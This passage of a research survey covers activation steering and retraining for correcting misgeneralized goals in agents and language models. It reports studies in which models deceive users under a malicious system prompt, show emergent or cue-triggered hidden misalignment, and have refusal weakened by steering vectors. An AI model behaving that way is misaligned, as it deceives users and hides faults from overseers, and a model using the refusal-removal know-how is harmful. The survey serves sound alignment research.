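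The vector therefore works mostly through what attention heads copy and through the multilayer perceptrons, and hardly at all by changing where the heads attend. Just 8% to 11% of the connections from the steering layer onward were enough to recover 85% of the effect. In the two smaller models, vectors made by three different methods relied on nearly the same connections, although their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. This overlap may partly explain why Joad and colleagues' eleven refusal directions had such similar effects.

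One attention head in Gemma converted all three steering vectors into output that promoted words like "forbidding". Other heads promoted words about harm, which Cheng and colleagues take as support for earlier findings that refusal steering mixes refusal with harmfulness. They tested only refusal, at one layer per model, and did not closely examine the multilayer perceptrons' role.

A vector may change a goal without changing attention, because the network may already attend to everything relevant and need only a different value to combine with it. Something like this happens when language models write rhymes. Still, freezing attention should weaken steering more when the vector gives the system something new to look for. An agent steered toward coins ought to look for coins, whereas a model steered to refuse everything needs no further information from the request.

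### Words that lead up to a rhyme

When a model writes the second line of a couplet, it has to end on a rhyme, and the earlier words should make that ending natural. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) steered the choice of rhyme in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference in mean activations between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering.

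The researchers tested whether the rest of the line had changed to suit the new ending. They removed the first line and the last word, then let the model fill in the last word without steering. In one example, steering toward "-ight" turned a line that began "Soaring above" and was heading for "sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Even without the first line, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely continuation. Across models, the new rhyme reappeared in steered lines nearly as often as the original rhyme reappeared in ordinary lines.

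In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried much of this effect. Throughout the second line, they attended to the end of the first, whatever word came next, and the information they copied mattered mostly near the end of the second line. When Maar and colleagues gave only these two heads their steered activations and left the rest of the model unsteered, this recovered 59% to 93% of the effect in four example couplets. A fixed attention pattern can evidently help carry out a plan, so Cheng and colleagues' result for attention doesn't by itself rule out a goal.

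Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause a particular later word and also shape the words before it so that they fit. Their simplest case is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" first. Amplifying the features for "accountant" made "an" more likely. To test whether this happened only because those features push directly toward "an", the researchers repeated the edit with all other features frozen. The effect was much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the original effect had gone through later features.

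The evidence from couplets is less settled. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often pick a rhyme in advance but seldom shape the line to reach it, while Maar and colleagues found signs of such shaping in every model they tested, including models from the same family. The two groups measured shaping differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Both require an intervention as evidence, as does *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which distinguishes the places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from those where replacing the activation changes it.

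In these experiments, editing an end also changes the means. But the end is only a word, and the means are words that commonly come before it in ordinary text. A model could learn that "an" goes before "accountant" without being able to find another means to an end when the usual one is blocked.

### A means-follow-ends test for goals

The hope behind editing a system's goal is that the system will find new ways to pursue the new goal without further edits. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed finding the concept inside an AI system that matches what people want, finding the system's internal search process, and pointing the search at that concept. A system with such a process would work out suitable actions itself. The use test, which keeps the edit fixed and moves the coin, can therefore be extended to any change that calls for different actions.

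The move-swap control has a close equivalent here. Let a(G, C) be the action that serves the new goal G in circumstances C, and let C* be different circumstances that call for a different action. The score is

P(action = a(G, C)) − P(action = a(G, C*))

where both probabilities describe what the edited system does in C. Suppose the coin is equally often to the left, to the right, or on a ledge above. An edit that only pushes the agent left will match the actual position a third of the time and a randomly chosen other position a third of the time, for a score of 0. An agent that heads for the coin 80% of the time, and splits its errors evenly between the other two directions, scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

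Changing the level in different ways helps identify what the edit put into the activation. In this table, the coin was to the left when the researcher made the edit.

| Change to the level | Edit pushes left | Edit sets a fixed destination | Edit makes the coin the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moves to the right | Goes left | Goes to the old spot | Goes right |
| Coin moves to a ledge | Goes left | Goes to the old spot | Climbs |
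| Wall blocks the direct path | Stops at the wall | Finds another way to the old spot | Finds another way to the coin |

The maze mouse with one clamped activation fits the fixed-destination pattern. For a correction, the coin has to be the goal.

An agent that had stopped detecting the end wall might also behave correctly in all three cases if it had some tendency to seek coins. The researcher could check for this by making the wall useful, for instance by placing a coin that the agent can reach only by jumping off the wall. If the edited agent can no longer use the wall, the edit removed its ability to detect it. An agent may also seek the coin but fail because it lacks the skill to reach it. A second agent trained to collect coins in the same levels would show what a capable coin-seeker can do there.

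Reaching the new goal more often does not show that an agent is pursuing it. After a small transplant of weights, the Craftax agent in *Searching for Goals* earned as much reward for killing cows as a copy retrained to do so, but the paper attributes this to "goal-conditioned reflexes". Placing a cow across a river would help distinguish such reflexes from pursuit of the goal, because agents in Craftax can build bridges. An agent pursuing cows would build one to reach the cow, while an agent with only a reflex that responds to nearby cows would stay on the bank.

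The same test could be applied to a language model, using an edit meant to replace the goal of pleasing the user with the goal of being accurate. The researcher would make the vector only from replies that agree or disagree, then give the model a search tool. If the edit works, the model should look up doubtful claims more often, agree when the search confirms them, and admit that it doesn't know when the tool is unavailable. A vector that only makes the model less likely to agree would not be expected to increase the number of searches.

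## Side effects and reliability

An edit that gives a model the right goal could still damage unrelated behavior. For example, the model might refuse harmless requests, stop agreeing with true statements or choose the wrong tools. Such damage has two general causes. Directions for different properties overlap, so an edit along one of them shifts the others too. Large edits also push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. A vector with no side effects may still be unreliable, because it may fail on some inputs or have the opposite of its intended effect.

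### Overlapping directions and oversized edits

Let u and r be two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3. Suppose u encodes honesty and r encodes refusal. Adding 10u to an activation shifts it along both:

along u: 10(u·u) = 10

along r: 10(u·r) = 3

The effect of a shift of 3 along r depends on how far apart the model's refused and answered requests typically are in that direction. If the gap is 4, an edit meant only for honesty shifts every request by three quarters of it, but if the gap is 40, the edit will hardly affect refusal.

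A researcher can remove the overlap before steering:

u′ = u − (u·r)r = u − 0.3r

Adding 10u′ shifts the activation along r by 10(0.3 − 0.3) = 0 and along u by 10(1 − 0.09) = 9.1. The intended shift falls by only 9%, which is the square of the cosine. With a cosine of 0.9, it would fall by 81%, because the two directions would be nearly the same. The subtraction also works only for directions that someone has measured, and a model has thousands of directions.

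Oversized edits do harm even when they don't overlap with anything else the activation encodes, because transformer layers rescale each activation to a standard length before processing it. Suppose an activation h has length 10 and the edit is at right angles to it. An edit of length 3 gives a total length of √(100 + 9) ≈ 10.4, so after rescaling, everything h encoded keeps about 96% of its strength. An edit of length 30 gives a total length of √(100 + 900) ≈ 31.6, and everything h encoded keeps only about 32%. This weakening may be why amplifying a feature for Western philosophy harmed a small model's exam results as badly as amplifying refusal did.

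### What stronger steering costs

The broadest measurements of these side effects are in Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025). They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including writing in capital letters, narcissism and imitating Marie Curie. They added each steering vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

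For most behaviors, the trait score peaked at a low or moderate steering coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. Only a minority of behaviors, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

Across all trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak simply told a model how to behave. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted. If those trials include the strongest coefficients, the averages exaggerate the cost of steering at a sensible strength. The trait scores varied by category:

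| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak infer that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. They steered at only one layer, and another might have worked better for the public figures. Either way, the result for misaligned behavior is worrying, because anyone with access to the model's activations can amplify such behavior about as easily as they can ask for it.

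Larger models show similar side effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B toward compassion by adding the same vector to every activation. At high coefficients, the average reply grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 82.2% to below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

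Damage can also build up over a conversation. Even at the coefficient that Herbster and colleagues judged best, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. Testing only one reply would miss most of this damage.

### Trait vectors that weaken safety training

Overlap can interfere with safety training even when a vector has no obvious connection to safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made difference-in-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and a model's awareness of what it is. They applied the vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered harmfully.

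On plainly worded requests, the vectors usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. On requests worded to get around safety training, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. The name of a vector's trait poorly predicted the vector's effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models safer.

Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast the rate of harmful answers changed with the coefficient:

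slope = (rate at 1.5 − rate at −1.5) / 3

In a linear fit, the vector's cosine with the refusal direction accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in this slope in five of the six models. With each 0.1 increase in cosine, the slope fell by 12.5 points per unit of coefficient for Qwen 7B and by 19.3 points for Qwen 32B. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship.

These figures are for the type of wording with the clearest effect. The line for Qwen 3B also appears, from its correlation and p-value, to have been fitted to only about nine vectors, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

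Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap caused the effect by removing it with the subtraction shown earlier. The vectors' average effect on harmful answers then shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B, for example, the average change under one kind of wording fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

That is surprisingly little for a property that accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the differences between vectors. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may occupy several directions, so a vector with one of them removed still overlaps with the others. This would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that eleven categories of refusal have distinct directions. Later layers may also turn the edited vector back into something that affects refusal. In both cases, the measured overlap would mostly be a sign of interference that happens by other routes. A developer can use the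 overlap to screen out risky vectors, but removing it doesn't make a vector safe.

Two behaviors can also be connected in a way that nobody would think to check. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The trained model showed almost no sign of either behavior until the researchers told it to explain science in Ducky's style. It then discouraged friendships in 45% of its replies, compared with none for a model that had not seen the documents. They report that steering can also make the model discourage friendships. A researcher who hadn't read the documents would have no reason to check whether a steering vector for Ducky's style overlaps with a direction for discouraging friendships.

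Vectors from narrow tasks can also have broad effects. Herbster and colleagues cite evidence that a vector made from a single misaligned example can cause misaligned behavior far beyond that example.

### Inputs on which a vector works backward

Tan, Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a steering vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A vector that worked on average could have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. They could not steer some behaviors at all, and vectors often worked poorly on prompts that differed from those used to make them. Bas and Novak add that, in the same research, some behaviors resisted steering at every layer and strength, and spurious biases contributed substantially to the effect on individual inputs.

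A steering vector's average effect can hide inputs on which it works in the wrong direction. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 2 on 70 inputs and lowers them by 1 on the other 30. The average change is +1.1, even though the vector made the desired answer less likely on 30% of the inputs. Researchers call those inputs anti-steerable. Such reversals may be tolerable when the aim is a more cheerful tone, but in an agent with the wrong goal, they would strengthen the behavior that steering was supposed to correct.

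*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, looks for properties of the activations that predict this unreliability. Its author used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. He made a vector for each set from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions.

His first predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference in activations. Suppose three pairs give the differences (4, 3), (4, −3) and (−1, 0). The steering vector is their mean, about (2.3, 0), and its cosines with the three differences are 0.8, 0.8 and −1, which average 0.2. Adding the vector moves the first two examples roughly toward the desired behavior but moves the third directly away.

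Question sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the six sets where steering worked worst, the individual differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering vector.

The second predictor was how well the steering vector's direction separates the two kinds of example:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂)/2)

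Suppose two groups of examples have bell-shaped distributions with means 2 apart. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ (the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation) is 4, and a cutoff halfway between the means puts about 2% of examples on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. Question sets with a higher d′ were also easier to steer.

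Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviors, the distance between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score. This may be partly because they didn't divide the distance by the spread. But that can't fully explain the disagreement, because in the thesis the most steerable sets also tended to have larger differences before that adjustment. The two experiments also measured success differently, one by the scores of two fixed answers and the other by a judge's rating of free text, and a predictor that works for one may not work for the other.

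### Whether better examples would help

More examples would probably not have fixed the unreliable vectors in the thesis. For most question sets, a vector made from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. The author also tried seven ways of writing the training examples, some with explicit instructions and some with worked demonstrations, but this didn't help much. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same question sets.

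He concludes that the problem lies in the behaviors themselves, because a single straight direction approximates some of them badly. The prompt experiment supports this fairly well, but another of his observations is weaker evidence than it seems. On question sets where the two kinds of example overlapped along the steering vector, a method for finding the best-separating direction found one that separated them completely. But he tested that direction on the same 1,000 activations he had used to find it, and Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. In a space that large, some direction will separate almost any 1,000 points, even if their labels are random.

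In an example with a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that steering vectors made from more examples could be used with larger coefficients before the text became incoherent.

Researchers can easily calculate both predictors from the training examples before steering the model. The predictors estimate how reliable a vector will be for a whole behavior, but they don't show which inputs it will backfire on.

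### Choosing the least damaging edit

Many different edits can move an activation the same distance toward a target, and some disturb the rest of the network less than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the least disruptive one with a method called COAST. If an edit changes h to h′, they measure the disturbance as

D = average of (g·(h′ − h))²

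where g runs over activations recorded on ordinary text. An edit scores badly if it moves h along directions that the network often uses.

COAST keeps the activation's length fixed and sets its cosine with the target direction to a chosen value. It then searches the activations that meet both conditions for the one with the smallest D. A simpler method, Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), meets the same conditions by rotating the original activation straight toward the target direction.

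A three-dimensional example shows where they differ. Let h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), let the target direction be the third axis, and let the edit raise the third coordinate to 0.6. Suppose ordinary text uses the three axes independently, so that D is a weighted sum of the squared changes.

| Edited activation | D with equal weights | D if the first axis has ten times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), straight rotation | 0.40 | 0.53 |
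| (0.60, 0.53, 0.60), first coordinate kept | 0.43 | 0.43 |

When every direction matters equally, the straight rotation is best, and COAST gives the same result as Slerp. But if the network uses the first axis heavily, it is better to leave that coordinate unchanged and change the second one more.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models away from refusal and measuring their accuracy on six small sets of general questions. Adding a vector, the usual method, lowered Gemma-2-9B's performance by 10% to 20% when it made the model comply with 30% to 40% of harmful requests. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition. COAST slowed the models by only 0.9% to 4.0%.

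The comparison with Slerp is much less impressive:

| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

With 100 questions per set, differences of a few tenths of a point in accuracy mean little. Most of the advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which both methods do. COAST also searches for a path around heavily used directions, but this added almost nothing in these tests.

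Nguyen and colleagues also report that D's correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six question sets in Qwen2.5-14B. But they varied D by changing the steering strength, so anything that grows with strength, including the length of the edit, would probably correlate with accuracy too.

### Editing only the activations that fall short

Herbster and colleagues avoid damage by leaving many activations alone. They train a linear classifier to separate honest from dishonest replies, which gives a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. At each token, they measure the activation's component along v, ρ = h·v, and edit it only if ρ < m. One version of the method moves the component to a fixed target value. The other version reflects it across the boundary:

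ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With α = 1, this is an exact mirror image. Suppose m = 2, the target value is 6, and the ordinary method adds 6 to everything:

| Component before the edit | Uniform addition | Move to target | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 7.9 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Both new versions leave the third activation alone, and the mirror barely changes the second, which was almost at the boundary already.

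To test this, Herbster and colleagues gave a model a role in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. They used a malicious system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to tell the model to deflect, and a user then asked about the work. Another model scored the answers for honesty and coherence in 112 such scenarios. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with exam accuracy measured separately.

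| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2% |
| Told to deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Told to deflect, uniform addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Told to deflect, move to target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Told to deflect, mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

In the honesty tests, only the mirror lowered exam scores less than uniform addition did, and it restored less honesty. The smaller drop may be partly due to weaker steering, and comparing the methods at equal honesty would show whether this is so. Both the mirror and moving activations to the target did better in the compassion tests. Moving activations to the target lowered exam scores by about 4 points and the mirror lowered them by almost nothing, compared with about 7 points for uniform addition. Their compassion scores were only slightly lower than with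 uniform addition.

The target method did badly on honesty because it classified ordinary exam questions as dishonest and so edited text that needed no correction. A classifier trained on confessions and evasions can't reliably classify a question about chemistry. As with conditional refusal steering, the rule for when to edit matters at least as much as the vector.

The chosen strengths were also large. The best mirror setting for honesty was α = 4, which moves a component of −1 in the example above to 23. The target value was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. These standard deviations are for averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens do, but the edits still probably took many activations outside their usual range.

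### Honesty outside the training scenarios

The honesty vector also worked in quite different settings. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with uniform addition, and 75.5% with the mirror.

In the game Among Us, impostors win by lying to the other players, the crewmates. Steering two impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. But the target method lowered the exam score by 16 points, so the mirror method's 80% is a more reliable measure of the effect of honesty.

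It is less clear what the honesty edit changes. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply tokens, and not the prompt, honesty reached just 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered both. They suggest that editing the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to answer. If so, much of the correction would come from changing how the model interprets its instructions, which is closer to altering its perception than to giving it a goal of honesty.

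### Failures that careful edits leave

Keeping an activation's length fixed prevents much of the damage from oversized edits, and editing selectively leaves activations that were already fine unchanged, as long as the boundary is in the right place. Overlap is harder to remove. COAST protects directions in proportion to their use in the reference text, and ordinary text contains few harmful requests. A direction that matters mainly for refusing them would probably get little weight, so COAST could weaken it with little penalty. Nguyen and colleagues let users give chosen features more weight, but users have to know which features need protection.

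Correcting one trait can also leave related faults in place. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Steering toward honesty raised its MASK score above the original model's, to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror, but 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers, respectively, were still misaligned.

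None of these methods handles inputs for which the vector points the wrong way. COAST moves every activation to the chosen cosine with the target direction, even when that direction is wrong for the input. Herbster and colleagues' methods use one direction both to decide whether an activation needs editing and to edit it. If that direction misrepresents an input, the methods may leave a dishonest reply alone or push an honest one toward deception. Their honesty scores are averages over scenarios, but a count of the scenarios in which steering lowered the score would show how often this happens.

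## Steering compared with retraining

A developer who finds steering too unreliable can retrain the network. Steering requires finding where the network represents the fault, usually by comparing examples that show the fault with examples that don't. Retraining requires no knowledge of the network's activations, but it does require situations in which the intended and proxy goals call for different behavior, and a reward that favors the intended goal in those situations. The CoinRun agent's original training levels included no such situations.

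### Training on levels that separate the goals

Retraining may fail if only a few levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Suppose a perfect agent scores 1 on every level, and the two goals require different behavior in a share α of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out that an agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. If α is 0.001, that agent averages at least 0.999, and ordinary training may never eliminate such a small shortfall.

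The paper proposes choosing training levels by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score:

regret = best possible score on the level − agent's score on the level

A program searches for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less reward than it could, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the search finds more levels that penalize this proxy goal, without anyone having to identify it in advance.

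In theory, training an agent to minimize its worst regret rules out goal misgeneralization. Because the agent sees the whole level, some policy gets the best possible score on every level and so has no regret. If training brings the agent's worst regret down to ε, its average score is within ε of the best on any mixture of those levels, even one in which the proxy always fails.

Experiments tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and most training levels have so few keys that collecting them all is worthwhile. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless enough levels distinguished it from the intended one. The share needed was about 10% in the first and third worlds and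 about 1% in the second.

In the first world, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most advanced method also made altered copies of high-regret levels and used a maze-solving algorithm to calculate the best possible score. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

Most real tasks have no such algorithm. The researchers instead estimated the best possible score on a level as the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. If a mouse has never reached the cheese on some level, its highest score and its current score are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 even though the true regret may be close to 1. In the world of keys and chests, agents seldom do well on a separating level by luck, and the level-altering method did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. When no training level separated the goals, the level-altering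 method could prevent misgeneralization only if its alterations could create levels that did.

The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels, which is doubtful for a fault like sycophancy. If people rate agreement highly even when the user is wrong, the model already gets the best available rating in those conversations, so a search for regret will find none there.

### What a second round of training leaves behind

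Those mice had regret-based training from the start, whereas a developer with a misgeneralized agent would have to train it further. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents retain from one stage of training to the next. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They then put each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

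Agents often kept their first goal after being trained on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another color still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though it had also developed a preference for crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also interfered with the second. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross developed an even stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

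Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features according to how readily the network learns each one. Suppose the fixed level is 10 and the network learns all features equally readily:

| Value | After training on a red diamond | After further training on a red cross |
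|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 7.5 |
| Diamond | 5 | 5 |
| Cross | 0 | 2.5 |
| Red diamond (old goal) | 10 | 12.5 |
| Red cross (new goal) | 5 | 10 |

The second stage succeeds, since the red cross reaches 10, but this agent would still choose the red diamond if it saw both. Real agents might not, because the network learned some shapes much faster than others, and crosses fastest. With learning rates fitted to the data, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that ignored everything before the last stage. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so the exact strength of the effect is uncertain.

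Nothing in the second stage penalized the old goal, because the red diamond never appeared. If the developer put it in the same mazes as the red cross and gave no reward for reaching it, then according to the model's equations, training would raise the value of crosses, lower the value of diamonds, and leave red almost unchanged because both objects are red. As in the grid worlds, only a situation with both objects separates the two goals. Brown and Young trained some agents with unrewarded objects present, but they measured persistence only in agents trained without such objects.

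### Emergent misalignment

The closest equivalent in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model learned something closer to the second. The comparison with CoinRun is imperfect because these training examples were bad, whereas the designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to collect coins.

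In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at its middle layer into 2.1 million features. Then they compared each feature's average activation on 44 questions that tend to bring out misbehavior, before and after fine-tuning the model on bad examples. They picked 1,000 features whose activation had risen, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of replies incoherent.

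The most effective of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on several kinds of bad data.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a simpler method the same year in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team subtracted a fine-tuned model's mean activations on aligned replies from its mean activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an ordinary model misaligned, and removing that direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

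Removing such a direction can reverse most of the behavior. In one model, removing a difference-in-means direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment by steering single features (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They also found that fine-tuning weakens features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, which subtracting a toxic persona would not necessarily restore.

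### When the direction comes from the wrong model

Soligo and colleagues concluded that models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If so, a developer could find the direction once and use it to correct many models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this convergence in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, pointing out that the earlier datasets all consisted of advice. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code.

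They then tried to correct the Olmo model that had learned from bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

The wrong direction more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers. Li and colleagues do not establish why. In the medical model, that direction may have carried something that limited the misbehavior. Although this result comes from one pair of models, it shows that a direction can correct one model and harm another with the same original weights.

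Finding attention heads in the same locations across models also doesn't necessarily mean they have the same function. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five heads it ranks highest recur in every misaligned model it examined, but it treats whether they function the same way in each model as a separate question.

Emergent misalignment is also unusually easy to correct by steering. The researchers had the model from before the bad training, so they could see what had changed and knew that the network had once behaved well. No earlier version of the CoinRun agent sought coins. A developer could compare the trained agent with its untrained network, but the difference would include everything the agent had learned, from jumping over lava to running right.

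### How far benign retraining goes

Retraining also works quickly on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on good examples in batches of four. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, the rate was 0.5%.

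The success with health advice is surprising if retraining needs situations that separate the goals, since the fault came from code. It makes sense once one lists what the model might have learned:

| What the model might have learned | Health question | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | Good advice | Secure code |
| Be malicious | Bad advice | Insecure code |
| Be malicious only when coding | Good advice | Insecure code |

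Retraining on good health advice gives evidence against the model being malicious in general, but it is compatible with malice confined to coding. Retraining on secure code gives evidence against both. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. These results suggest that retraining on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehavior beyond coding.

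Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested directly for malice that depends on a cue. They asked the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples. They tried two ways of using benign conversations to prevent or correct the fault in GPT-4o:

| Training | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, with the coding cue |
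|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% benign conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% benign conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 benign conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in benign examples mostly taught the model when to misbehave, so a developer who asked it only the plain questions would have thought it nearly harmless.

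Retraining afterward did much better. Only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten of the 2,400 collected by asking three trained models eight questions 100 times each. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some of the fault remained, but Dubiński and colleagues' evidence for hidden misalignment is far weaker for this correction than for mixing.

The cue can be an everyday topic such as fishing. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe and contained no fish. Afterward, 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

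Li and colleagues took measurements that may explain why such cues work. They calculated how far each test question's activations in the model before fine-tuning were from the average for the bad training examples. Questions closer to the training examples drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If the same holds after retraining, a developer should look hardest for remaining misbehavior on questions that resemble the original bad examples, which requires knowing what those examples were.

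### Adding the unwanted direction during training

Steering and retraining can also be combined. Suppose a developer has to train a model on useful data that might also make it malicious. The developer could subtract a vector for malice from the model's activations after training. A less obvious method, called preventative steering, is to add the vector during training and remove it afterward.

To see why adding malice might prevent it, let t be the amount of the trait that best fits the training examples, α the amount the vector supplies, and s the amount the model comes to produce by itself. Training pushes the total s + α toward t, so it tends to end with

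s = t − α

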